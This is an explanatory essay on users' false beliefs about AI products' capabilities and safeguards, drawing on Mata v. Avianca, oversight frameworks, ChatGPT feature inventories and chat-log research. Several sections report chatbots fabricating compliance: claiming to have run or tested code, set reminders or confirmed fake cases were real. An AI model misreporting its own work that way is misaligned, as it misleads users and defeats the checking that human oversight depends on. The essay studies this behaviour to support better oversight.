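# Users' false beliefs about the capabilities and safeguards of AI products

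## Imagined features and why human oversight depends on users' beliefs

People who use AI products often credit them with features they do not have. Some of these are imagined capabilities, such as opening a link or recalling last week's conversation. Others are imagined safeguards, such as an automatic fact-checker or a moderator who reads the output. Whether a belief is false depends on the deployment, meaning the tools, settings, version and subscription plan that the user has. False beliefs matter for safety because many AI products rely on users to catch errors, and users who think another check is already running have less reason to look for them.

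A well-documented example is *Mata v. Avianca*, heard in a New York federal court. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit as filed too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed federal case law to answer, but he practised in state courts and his firm's research service gave him little access to federal decisions. He could have paid for a fuller subscription, as Lyon (2023) points out in *Fake Cases Real Consequences*. According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), Schwartz had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, had never used it, and assumed that it was "like a super search engine". He first asked it to argue his side, and it returned general statements without any cases. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT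 generated names, citations and excerpts of decisions that no court had issued, which Schwartz included in the brief.

The search-engine assumption also explains how Schwartz dealt with warning signs. Before one of his submissions to the court, he looked for the full text of one decision, "Varghese", and could not find it. He told the court that he had supposed it was unpublished, appealed or hard to access, and said, "I just never thought it could be made up." That reasoning is fair for a search engine, which may return a poor match but does not write the documents it lists.

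In one of his two accounts, Schwartz also imagined a safeguard. He asked ChatGPT whether "Varghese" was a real case and whether the others were fake, and ChatGPT replied that all were real and could be found in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. In an affidavit in May 2023, he said these replies had misled him. This account implies he believed that ChatGPT had checked its answer against some outside record, when it had only produced more text. In June, however, Schwartz swore that he had asked the question only after a court order in May had made him suspicious, and that the answer had confirmed his suspicion. Castel called the explanations "shifting and contradictory", found bad faith, and imposed a $5,000 penalty on Schwartz, his firm and the colleague who had signed the brief. The evidence is therefore stronger for the search-engine assumption, which fits what Schwartz did from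 his first prompts on. Castel rejected only the claim that Schwartz still could not imagine fabricated cases as late as May. The evidence that Schwartz believed ChatGPT could verify its own answers is his own testimony, which the court did not trust.

### Mental models and affordances

Schwartz had a mental model, a person's working idea of how a system operates, used to predict what it will do. In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman describes watching people think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on several kinds of pocket calculator. Only one kind needed clearing before each new problem, but people pressed CLEAR on all of them, often several times. They had used many calculators and mixed up which feature belonged to which. Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and have no firm boundaries between similar devices. Schwartz similarly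 applied the rules of legal search tools to another program with a box for typing questions.

Norman's notation distinguishes a system, *t*, from the user's mental model of it, *M(t)*, and a researcher's picture of that mental model, *C(M(t))*. An imagined feature is a part of *M(t)* that corresponds to nothing in *t*. Nobody observes *M(t)* directly, so researchers construct *C(M(t))* from testimony, survey answers and chat logs. Schwartz's two affidavits show how much that picture can depend on when someone is asked and what consequences they face for the answer.

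The psychologist J. J. Gibson used the word affordance for an action that the world makes possible for a particular person or animal. Norman (1999), in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, distinguished this from the perceived affordance, the action that a user thinks is possible. For example, in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things* (2013), Norman admits to pushing doors that he should pull, and people now call such doors "Norman doors". He also remarks that every screen within reach affords touching, though only some screens respond. Similarly, a chat window accepts any request a person can type, including "check this against Westlaw", but its appearance doesn't show which requests the product can carry out.

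Perceived affordances come mostly from what a design shows. Communication researchers later proposed the term "imagined affordance", which also covers expectations that users bring from hopes, fears, other products and hearsay. In their example, many Facebook users thought the News Feed showed all their friends' posts, when an algorithm chose which ones to show. Some who missed a friend's important post blamed themselves. On this view, expectations need not be conscious. A user may act as though a chatbot checks its facts without ever having consciously thought that it does.

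### Automation bias and overreliance

Research on automation adds two more terms, automation bias and overreliance. Automation bias is a person's tendency to use an automated aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a standard definition that Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues quote in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). It leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Overreliance is the behaviour of accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible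 AI* (2025) also uses the term for handing over decisions that the user should have kept.

The effect can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Where the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures to practice. The experiment does show that a belief about where advice comes from, reinforced by ten correct suggestions, can lead experts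 to give different ratings than they otherwise would have. It did not test belief in any particular feature.

That difference matters because a false belief about a feature can cause overreliance even in someone without automation bias. If a fact-checker reviewed every answer, it would be sensible to check less. A user who checks less because she wrongly believes there is a fact-checker is reasoning well from a false premise. Telling her to be more vigilant would not correct that belief, so she needs to learn that the fact-checker does not exist.

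### Oversight as a chain

Human oversight is a person's ability to notice that an AI system has gone wrong and to step in effectively. European law requires it for high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides it into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring works only if signs of trouble are available and the person detects them and interprets them correctly. Intervention requires someone with the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. Sterz and colleagues add that the person must know enough about the risk, be in control of their own conduct and want to do the job properly. For an ordinary user, most of this means knowing what can fail, checking for it, noticing it and being able to intervene. If any of these is missing, an error can get through.

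Schwartz's oversight failed because he did not know that ChatGPT could fabricate cases. By his own account, he therefore did not read the cases it gave him with that possibility in mind.

Oversight also fails when people believe that someone or something has already done the checking. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI in clinical decisions, calls one form of this "AI Omission Trust", in which clinicians treat a missing alert or a low risk score as active reassurance. In Mata's case, one lawyer trusted another in a similar way. Schwartz could not appear in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca read it for style but opened none of the cases, because he had worked with Schwartz for more than twenty-five years and trusted him. His signature certified to the court that he had made a reasonable inquiry into the law, so anyone who relied on it was relying on a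 check that had not happened.

People can fail to notice a problem even when the sign of it is in plain view. Gaube and colleagues list prior beliefs among the things that shape how people interpret such signs. Schwartz had a strong sign when he could not find a supposedly published decision, but he assumed that he just didn't have access to it.

Users may also imagine an ability to intervene that they do not have. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. Suppose a user lets an AI agent reorganise a folder, believing that he can undo whatever it does. If he cannot, he will not get the files back even if he spots a mistake a second later. The belief also does harm before the agent acts, because people approve actions less carefully when mistakes seem easy to fix.

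False beliefs do not explain every failure of oversight, as the later part of the Mata case shows. Two weeks after the brief, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Schwartz read this, and he and LoDuca could have withdrawn the brief at any time. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had come clean then. They lacked the will to do the job properly, and teaching them about ChatGPT would not have changed that.

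These frameworks are also harder to apply to everyday products. Gaube and colleagues write about people whom an organisation has assigned to oversight and trained for it, and they state that oversight does not arise incidentally, though they allow that one person may be both user and overseer. Someone with a chatbot on her phone fills both roles, but nobody appointed or trained her. She can rely only on her own idea of the product to judge what can fail and what she can do about it.

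### When features and beliefs come apart

A product either has a given feature or lacks it, and a user either believes it has the feature or does not. The table below shows the four combinations. Gaver (1991) drew up an early version in *Technology Affordances*, based on the information an object gives about its possible uses. For example, a handle suggests pulling even when the door is locked. The table below replaces that information with the user's belief and gives Gaver's terms in brackets.

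| | User believes in the feature | User does not believe in it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature exists | Accurate belief (perceptible affordance): the assistant has web search, and the user asks it to look up today's exchange rate. | Overlooked feature (hidden affordance): the assistant keeps notes from earlier chats, but the user thinks each chat starts blank and types in a colleague's medical details. |
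| Feature does not exist | Imagined feature (false affordance): the chatbot has no access to court records, but a lawyer asks it whether a case is real and takes the reply for a lookup. | Accurate disbelief (correct rejection): the assistant cannot recall a sent e-mail, and the user, who knows this, reads the draft before approving it. |

Both mismatches lead to mistakes. Overlooking a feature can expose private information, as in the table, or leave a working stop button unused, but more often it only wastes effort. A user who does not know that a product runs the code it writes will run the code herself, and the second test does no harm. Norman's calculator users did similar unnecessary work when they pressed CLEAR on machines that did not need it.

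Believing in an imagined feature usually makes users less safe, because they skip a check they would otherwise have made. The harm depends on how many errors that check would have caught, so there is none for a user who never checks anything. Users may also fail to discover that a feature is missing, because a chatbot without it can still produce a reply that looks like success. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined chat logs in which people asked for things the model could not do, and found five recurring kinds of response. Some were refusals or qualified answers, from which a user could learn the model's limits. Another was fabricated compliance, in which the assistant presents a task as done when it had no means of doing it. Schwartz got replies of this kind when he asked for cases, and each one gave him more evidence for his mistaken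 belief. The logs cannot establish how often such replies mislead users, because a user who leaves after one may have been satisfied or may have given up.

### Trust is a separate question

False beliefs about a product's features are different from too much trust in AI. Trust is a general attitude that comes in degrees, while a belief about a feature concerns one fact about one deployment and is either true or false. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* makes the related point that appropriate reliance requires people to understand what a system can and cannot do, and that raising trust alone will not achieve it.

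A user can distrust a product and still have false beliefs about its features, or trust it and know its features well. The people in Norman's study distrusted their calculators, or at least their own grasp of them. One wrote down partial results because she was afraid of wiping the memory. They still mixed up the features of different calculators and were often unsure which machine had which. With AI products, a user might think that a chatbot talks nonsense half the time but wrongly believe that a filter removes anything dangerous before it reaches her. Another might think highly of the same chatbot and know exactly which tools it lacks. Judged by a survey question about trust, the first user would seem more careful. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would not help her, since she already believes that and is counting on the filter.

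## Comparing what a product does with what its users think it does

Identifying false beliefs about a product requires examining the product as well as its users. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people as they used Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's Edge browser. Participants most often thought of Copilot as a search engine that looks up the prompt on the web and summarises what it finds. This was close to the truth, because Copilot runs a Bing search and builds its reply on the results. Steven Schwartz was wrong to think of ChatGPT the same way.

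### Writing a feature inventory

A feature inventory is a dated list of what a deployment can and cannot do and which safeguards it has. Missing features need entries too, since those are the features users wrongly believe the product has. A short inventory can start with web access, code execution, memory, filters, human review, data retention, and the ability to keep acting after a reply ends or to undo actions.

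ChatGPT is a useful example because its features vary so much from one user to the next. OpenAI's *ChatGPT capabilities overview*, a help page from December 2026, lists the main tools but adds that ChatGPT may use them "depending on your subscription level and settings". OpenAI covers the details on separate pages, with web access in *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, running code in *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, memory in *Memory in ChatGPT*, later actions in *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, filters in *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* and deletion in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. It discusses human review where it explains how it handles consumer data, and it has another page on ChatGPT agent, which acts on websites for the user. Few people will have read all of these, so most users are probably guessing about some of the entries below.

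| Feature | What exists | Conditions and gaps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web access | ChatGPT searches when it judges that a question needs it, or when the user selects Search. All plans have it. | Usage limits apply, and citations can be wrong. | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Code execution | ChatGPT writes and runs Python for some data-analysis tasks. | The Python environment cannot reach the web. | OpenAI, June 2026 |
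| Memory | ChatGPT can draw on saved memories and past chats. | It does not keep every detail, and plans and regions differ. | OpenAI, October 2026 |
| Action after the reply ends | ChatGPT can run scheduled tasks and watch for changes. | Free users get 3 active tasks and Pro users 15. Voice chats do not support them. | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| Filters | A setting makes replies more cautious on sensitive topics. Teen accounts have it on by default. | OpenAI does not guarantee that every reply will be appropriate. | OpenAI, November 2026 |
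| Human review | Authorised people may read chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or improve models. | Approving a reply before the user sees it is not among the reasons. | OpenAI, December 2026 |
| Retention | Saved chats stay until the user or a workspace policy deletes them. OpenAI then schedules permanent deletion within 30 days. | There are legal and security exceptions, and files saved separately remain. | OpenAI, November 2026 |
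| Undo | ChatGPT agent asks for confirmation before high-impact actions. | Nobody can restore a deleted chat, and ChatGPT cannot cancel a restaurant booking. | OpenAI, undated; OpenAI and OpenAI, November 2026 |

An inventory of a product's features should include combinations of features that users are likely to assume work together. For example, ChatGPT can search the web and run Python, so a user might reasonably expect its Python code to download a file from a web address. The code can't do this, so the user has to upload the file or connect a source that holds it.

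One name can also cover different features. Web search is normally live, but some organisations use the configuration described in OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*, where ChatGPT uses copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored. An employee there who asks for this morning's news may get yesterday's. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, access also depends on workspace settings and, in some cases, on the person's role. A belief about search that is correct for one employee could therefore be wrong for a colleague.

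Entries also go out of date. When OpenAI announced the memory feature in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, it told users that temporary chats "won't use memory", and it repeated this in an FAQ in June 2026. By October, users could choose to let a temporary chat use their existing memories. Someone who learned the rule in June and still relies on it may now have a false belief. In the same month, Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) reported that the new scheduled tasks were coming to Go and the more expensive plans. By November free users had them too, so a free user who remembers the announcement may be overlooking a feature.

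Knowing which model a product uses isn't enough to tell what the product can do. Gabrielle O'Brien and colleagues give an example in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. In 2023 OpenAI gave GPT-4 a tool for running Python, but at first only paying subscribers who switched it on had it, so other people were using GPT-4 without it.

Help pages are more specific than marketing, but the maker still writes them, so someone should also test the product from the kind of account its users have. Asking the assistant what it can do is a poor test, because assistants sometimes describe abilities they lack. A better test has a result the assistant could not produce by guessing. To test web access, the tester can put a random string of letters on a new web page and ask the assistant to read it out. To test memory, she can mention an invented pet's name in one chat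 and ask for it in another. To test scheduled tasks, she can set a reminder, close the app and see whether the reminder arrives.

Such a test is better at confirming that a feature exists than at showing that it is missing. ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, so it may answer from its training data even when search is available. The tester should select Search by hand and try several times before recording the feature as missing. Outsiders cannot test some entries in the inventory, such as who reads chats or whether OpenAI has erased a deleted file from its servers. The inventory should mark these as based on the company's statements.

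### Interviews and think-aloud tasks

The next step after the inventory is to find out what users believe. Seymour and colleagues interviewed people and had them think aloud while doing tasks with Copilot, in sessions of about an hour. Participants looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient, then planned a weekend visit with transport, a museum and a restaurant. After each task, the interviewer asked why Copilot had included that information, why it had chosen those links and what else it might have returned.

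Participants commonly said that they would check any result with real consequences. During the observed tasks, however, they were usually satisfied just to see citations, and one explained that she would not open the cited website because "I don't want to spend more time on it". Her behaviour doesn't strictly contradict the stated intention, since nothing important depended on these answers. But interviews alone would probably have given too favourable a picture of participants' checking.

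The method can also change the behaviour it is meant to record. One participant had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and approved of a citation because it seemed to come from a health service body. The participant did not notice that "thyme" was part of a mnemonic for talking to people in distress until the interviewer asked what the website was about. Without that question, the participant might well have missed this.

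The setting may have shaped the beliefs too. The interviewer began by asking Copilot about the weather in London, to show that it had access to current information. While it worked, Copilot displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho". Participants who then described it as a search engine had good reason to, but they might have described a plain chat window differently. All 20 participants were students at one university, 17 were women, and Seymour and colleagues did not control which version of Copilot each person used.

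Interviews are good at revealing beliefs that a survey writer would not have thought to ask about. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about chatbots and the services connected to them. They found four mental models, which differed in the role people gave the chatbot. Participants had a simpler and more consistent picture of third-party ecosystems such as ChatGPT's than of first-party ones such as Google Gemini's, and they trusted the third-party ones more. The sample is too small to show how common each model is among users at large.

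Asking users how a product works can also create the belief that the question is supposed to uncover. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), a participant said that ChatGPT uses computing power to generate something to send to its model, then added, "I never thought about that before." She may have made up her explanation on the spot. In *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), some participants who were asked where a chatbot's answers came from said they had no idea, while others guessed that the answers were connected to their earlier web searches. An interviewer who presses for an explanation may record a guess as a mental model, so it is better to accept "I don't know" as an answer.

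### Surveys and prediction tasks

A forced-choice survey can estimate how many people hold a belief that interviews have revealed. A question might be "Does this assistant check its facts against an outside source before it replies?", with the options "yes", "no" and "not sure". Researchers can then compare the answers with how well people do when they use the product. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) did this with several dialogue systems. Each of eight expectations about the system, for example that it would recognise only keywords, was associated with a significant difference in at least one outcome, such as the length of the dialogue, its success or the user's trust in the system. The differences were generally largest where an expectation did not match the system's behaviour.

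These results support comparing users' beliefs with the actual product, because the same expectation can help with one system and hinder with another. The individual effects are less certain. Eight expectations and five outcomes give 40 comparisons for each system, and about two would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold. Users also held their expectations before the study began, so those who expected different things may have differed in other ways, such as experience.

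The wording of a survey question can suggest a belief that the respondent did not already hold. A user who has never wondered whether the assistant checks its facts may tick "yes" because it sounds plausible. One way to detect this is to include features that the product lacks and that few people would believe it has. If 40% of respondents say that the assistant checks its facts, but 25% also say that it telephones a librarian, many of the 40% are probably ticking boxes carelessly. The survey should also include some real features, so that someone who distrusts everything does not appear well informed.

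Prediction tasks avoid some of this by describing a situation without technical vocabulary and asking what will happen. For example, a researcher might ask, "Yesterday you told the assistant that you are allergic to nuts. Today you open a new chat and ask for a biscuit recipe. Will it take your allergy into account?" The researcher can then try the same thing on the user's own deployment and compare the result with the prediction. Seymour and colleagues found that many of their participants expected Copilot to give the same answer to an identical question at a later date, as long as its sources had not changed. That belief would suit a prediction task.

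People can make the right prediction for the wrong reason. A user who thinks that a chatbot contains a calculator will predict that it can add 9 and 10, and so will a user who knows that it has no calculator but was trained on many sums. A prediction task has to use a case where the two beliefs lead to different predictions, such as multiplying two very long numbers. Even then, people may think harder about a hypothetical case than they do at work.

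### What users ask for in chat logs

Chat logs record what people request when no researcher is asking them questions. O'Brien and colleagues took their logs from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations came from a website where anyone could use GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in return for sharing their chats. The chatbot's developers had not connected the models to any tools, so it could not search the web, run code, open files, produce images or remember earlier conversations. The researchers therefore knew that it could not fulfil requests for any of these things.

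O'Brien and colleagues first collected candidate misconceptions at a workshop of about 45 software researchers. One researcher described a chatbot that said a task would take several weeks, and a user who came back weeks later to ask how it was going. Another had a colleague who thought that uploading a data file would stop the chatbot from making things up about it. To see what showed up in practice, O'Brien and colleagues then read 500 random conversations and narrowed their list to eight codes, or categories of request, that readers could recognise fairly reliably.

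For the revised 2026 version of the study, the team screened 11,429 English conversations containing Python code. One AI model flagged anything that might fit a label, and a second re-examined the flags, which left 957 conversations. A third model then applied labels using the written definitions, and O'Brien accepted or rejected each one. The team then removed duplicates, chats in other languages and four conversations that the software could not process. This left 754 hand-checked conversations, 450 of which had at least one label.

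| Code | Conversations | Example of a request | Conversations with an explicit refusal | Users who did it in more than one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web access | 221 | "look at this website, it shows how to create lag in mlforecast" | 25.3% | 26 of 144 (18%) |
| Algebra | 85 | "compute the integral of x^(-1/3) from 0 to 27" | 25.9% | 7 of 77 (9%) |
| Code execution | 84 | "can you run the above code and test if it works" | 35.7% | 7 of 70 (10%) |
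| Non-text output | 62 | "make an image of a horse with 3 heads" | 62.9% | 0 of 62 |
| Memory of earlier chats | 8 | "do you remember our last convo?" | Not reported | Too few users |
| Access to the user's computer | 7 | "copy the code to my clipboard" | Not reported | Too few users |
| Knowledge of recent releases | 6 | "Migrate ths code to the latest openai api" | 0 of 6 | Too few users |
| Clearing the chat by command | 5 | "clear" | 0 of 5 | Too few users |

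Software had picked out the 754 conversations because they looked suspicious, so 450 out of 754 is not an estimate of how common misconceptions are. The 450 are about 4% of all 11,429 conversations. In the earlier random sample of 500, at least two readers agreed on a possible misconception in 50, or 10%. The readers used a wider and looser set of codes for that sample, which may explain much of the difference.

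To test how far readers agree on what counts, three of the researchers separately labelled 30 conversations. They reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure rose to 0.72 after they corrected two oversights and decided that asking for an equation, without asking for the answer, did not count as algebra. The 0.62 is the better estimate of how far independent readers would agree, because the 0.72 comes from the same conversations after the researchers had discussed them. Later, three co-authors each reviewed 100 conversations and agreed with O'Brien almost completely, at 0.91 to 0.97. They could see her labels as they worked, so this was a check for mistakes and is only weak evidence that they would have chosen the same labels themselves.

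### Five kinds of reply

The five kinds of reply that O'Brien and colleagues found differ in how much they reveal about the chatbot's limits, and a single conversation could contain several.

The most informative reply was a refusal, such as "I am not able to browse the internet". Phrases like "I cannot" and "I don't have access to" appeared in 138 of the 450 labelled conversations, or 30.7%. Some refusals gave the wrong reason. The chatbot told one user who wanted data from a website that collecting it would be unethical, when in fact the chatbot could not open the page.

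A second kind was an answer with a qualification. When asked for a program to extract data from a particular web page, the chatbot would invent names for the page's components and add that the details depended on how the site was built. A careful reader could work out from this that the chatbot had not seen the page.

Sometimes the chatbot switched to a different task. One user asked for 56 to the power of 79, times 9,206, and received a Python script. The user had to ask, "What would Python say if I put that in?", before the chatbot said that it could not run Python. Another user who got code instead of an answer complained of having asked "just a normal math question".

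In fabricated compliance, a chatbot falsely claims to have done what the user asked. Schwartz got this kind of reply when he asked for cases. In another case, the chatbot gave key points from a documentation page it had not opened, and they described a different method from the one on the page. It told another user, "I have set a reminder", though it had no way to send one. The content of such a reply can still be right. When the chatbot wrote "Here's the result of running the above code", it had not run anything, but the output may have been correct if the program was short.

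The clearest example of how a false belief can discourage checking is a case where a user told the chatbot to test its code before submitting it, if it could. The chatbot replied with code that it described as "tested against another website to ensure functionality". Anyone who believed this was relying on a safeguard that didn't exist and had a reason to skip their own test.

Finally, the chatbot often attempted the task without mentioning any limitation. In what looked like a homework problem, one user asked for the Earth's effective temperature, and the chatbot calculated about 0.6 kelvin, close to absolute zero. The usual answer is about 255 kelvin, but the user went on to the next problem.

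Some users did discover that the chatbot had misled them. One was playing a chess-like game in which a random number decided the rook's moves, and kept asking whether the chatbot had really called a random function until it admitted that its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples". In another case, the chatbot's advice led the user away from the cause of an error. The chatbot had guessed the column names in a weather dataset that it could not open, and the program crashed. It then advised the user to make sure that those columns existed, without saying that it had made them up.

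### Whether visible failure corrects beliefs

The two right-hand columns of the table suggest that people learn from failures they can see. A text-only chatbot, which cannot easily fake an image, refused in 62.9% of the conversations where a user asked for one, and no user asked for one again in a second conversation. Reading a web page is easier to fake, and the chatbot refused in only 25.3% of the conversations where a user asked it to do so. Of those users, 18% asked again in another conversation, and these repeat users accounted for nearly half of all the web-access conversations.

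Seeing a chatbot fail may lead users to change what they ask for. One user who was learning about pendulums received several picture links that failed to display, and then asked for a program that would draw a pendulum instead. But another user kept asking for graphs of stock prices over five turns, although the chatbot had indicated that it could not make images.

O'Brien and colleagues offer a rival explanation that would also produce the pattern in the table. People who are visibly disappointed may stop using the chatbot or take that task elsewhere, so they drop out of the log with their beliefs unchanged. People who receive a convincing fabrication have more reason to return.

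Users who asked for images were the least active overall, as the rival explanation would predict, and less active users have fewer chances to repeat anything. In a further analysis, the researchers therefore adjusted for the total number of conversations each user had in the Python collection, and the differences between the codes remained. This is evidence against the simplest version of the rival explanation, in which image users repeated less only because they chatted less. The adjustment does not rule out that some users kept using the chatbot for programming and went to an image generator for pictures.

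The other rows of the table fit poorly with the idea that refusals alone correct beliefs. The chatbot refused algebra and web-access requests at almost the same rate, but twice the share of users repeated requests for web access. It refused to run code more often than it refused to do algebra, but users repeated the two kinds of request at about the same rate. How often people need something may matter more than refusals, since a programmer may want documentation read every day but a picture of a three-headed horse only once.

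The comparison also has statistical weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues identified users by internet address, which several people can share and one person can change. Seeing no repeats among 62 image users is compatible with a true repeat rate of up to about 6%. The researchers also excluded people who asked for a picture and seemed happy to receive code for drawing it, which removed some image requests that had not been refused. An experiment could do better by randomly giving people either a refusal or a fabricated success, then asking everyone, including those who stop using the product, what they think it can do.

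### Beliefs that leave no trace in the log

A request can imply a belief that the user doesn't hold. Someone who types "draw me the circuit" may be testing the chatbot, or may have pasted in a homework sheet without reading every line. The researchers suspected pasted coursework in 17.6% of the labelled conversations, and in 30.6% of those about algebra. For this reason, they refer to "potential misconceptions" throughout.

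Their counts are lower bounds on the number of such requests, because the software may have missed some and people read only what it flagged. The number of false beliefs could be lower than the counts, since some of the people who made these requests may not have held one. Refusals are probably undercounted too, because the phrase search missed indirect ones.

The chats are also from 2023 and 2024, and many of the labelled requests would be sensible in today's ChatGPT, which can search the web, run Python and make images. The users were English-speaking, mostly interested in programming and probably more technical than average. The figures therefore cannot be used to estimate how many people now hold a given false belief. They are better evidence that people carry expectations from one chatbot to another, and that a chatbot's replies often fail to correct those expectations.

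The most serious gap for human oversight concerns safeguards that users only imagine. Users reveal an imagined capability when they ask for it, but someone who thinks a moderator reads every reply has no reason to mention it. Several codes that came close to covering such beliefs failed. For instance, when users asked the chatbot to "check if code has any problem", O'Brien and colleagues could not tell whether the users expected it to run the program or only read it. The logs also don't usually show whether users checked an answer afterwards, because people do that in other windows.

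## Checking for false beliefs about memory and learning

In the logs that O'Brien and colleagues studied, users rarely asked about earlier chats. But anyone who corrects an assistant, or tells it something private, is acting on some belief about what it will keep.

People use the word "memory" for at least four things: the text of the current conversation, saved facts that the product brings into later chats, search over past chats, and training on users' data. A correction affects each differently, so a user can be right about one and wrong about the rest.

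### What a correction changes

*PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark for unwanted effects of long-term memory, describes the basic arrangement with a short formula. The assistant's software keeps a set of statements about the user, M, such as "is vegetarian". In a new chat, it places M in front of the user's question, q, and the model f_θ generates a reply from the combined text. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Two more terms, c for the conversation so far and r for passages retrieved from old chats, extend the formula to all four kinds of memory:

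y ~ f_θ(M + r + c + q)

The model's reply depends on the text it receives and on its parameters. The model seems to follow a conversation because the software sends the earlier messages again with every new one.

| Kind of memory | What a typed correction does |
|---|---|
| Current conversation (c) | It takes effect at once, but only in this chat. |
| Saved facts (M) | It carries over to later chats if memory is on and the software saves it. |
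| Search over past chats (r) | It becomes part of the history, where a later search may find it. The original error stays there too. |
| Training (θ) | It changes nothing at the time. A later model may or may not reflect it. |

Actual products mix these. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes ChatGPT's newer memory, in which a background process goes through many past chats and keeps a summary up to date. Users can correct the summary, but according to OpenAI, the option "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to raise the matter and leaves the source in place. To remove a fact completely, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it first came up, and any copies in files or connected apps. Claude also lets users change its memory by typing a correction in a chat. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that the update applies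 from the next conversation.

Training is a separate process. OpenAI may train on chats and memories from personal accounts if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Google has reviewers suggest better responses for some chats with its assistant, Gemini, and according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), these suggestions help its models respond better in future. One user's correction is a tiny part of the material for a later model, and nobody can count on it having an effect.

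### What users think memory is

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students in their early twenties, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up stored text and adding it to the prompt.) Two researchers separately coded a fifth of the material and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.90. The team found four mental models among the participants.

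Some participants thought of memory as a buffer for a single dialogue. One said it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues". People with this belief would open a new chat to reset an assistant that kept following a bad instruction.

Others believed that memory was part of the training data. One participant thought the company relabelled past chats and put them into the model, and worried about where the data would end up. This belief is partly right, since companies train on some chats, but training is not how an assistant recalls one user's details.

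A more technical group described memory as an active process that selects or summarises. One participant called it the model's "own summary of the input", and another imagined the system extracting important points and storing them separately. These are fairly good descriptions of saved facts. The first participant didn't want the feature at all and preferred each task to be independent.

Other participants said they had no idea. One was unsure whether a memory function existed, and an AI researcher admitted to never having used it.

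These beliefs are less closely linked to what people did than the list suggests. Zhang and colleagues tie only the new-chat reset directly to a mental model. They argue that people who expect a chat to vanish will disclose more, which is plausible, but one participant with that belief also reported filtering out significant personal data before typing. The single-dialogue belief may also have been true for some of the people who held it. It is false for ChatGPT with memory on, but participants used several assistants, including the Chinese product Kimi, and it may be true of some of those.

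In July and August 2023, before ChatGPT had saved memories, researchers interviewed 19 people, including the participant who had never thought about how ChatGPT generates text, and asked them to draw how the system worked. All but one used ChatGPT. Eight participants pictured a "super searcher" that looks up keywords and combines the results, four described something close to magic, and six, all with technical backgrounds, described a model that predicts one word after another.

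They were also divided on what happened to their messages afterwards. Eight thought the company used their input only to judge the quality of replies, for instance by noting which ones had satisfied people. Ten thought their input became training data, and two of those believed it trained a personal model. One of the two had noticed the answers improving as a conversation went on. To the user, this looks just like learning, but it needs no training, because each new message gives the model more text to work from.

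### What ChatGPT saved without a request

Researchers can use donated data to check what a product kept against what interviewees expect it to keep. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) compared 179,057 ChatGPT conversations with the memories ChatGPT had stored. The 1,057 users lived in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and had donated their full chat histories in February 2026. The files of 766 users contained a total of 7,051 memories.

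To find out who had initiated each memory, Zaman and Hoque searched the user's message just before it for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for typing errors. Only 4.64% of the memories followed such a request. ChatGPT had saved the rest without one.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, had already found that nearly the same share of memories, 96%, were unrequested. They studied 2,050 memories from 80 users, mostly in the United States and Europe. The two results are not fully independent, because both teams identified requests by trigger words, which may miss a request for a lasting change such as "from now on, use British spelling". Still, the true share of unrequested memories could be close to half only if the word lists missed a great many requests.

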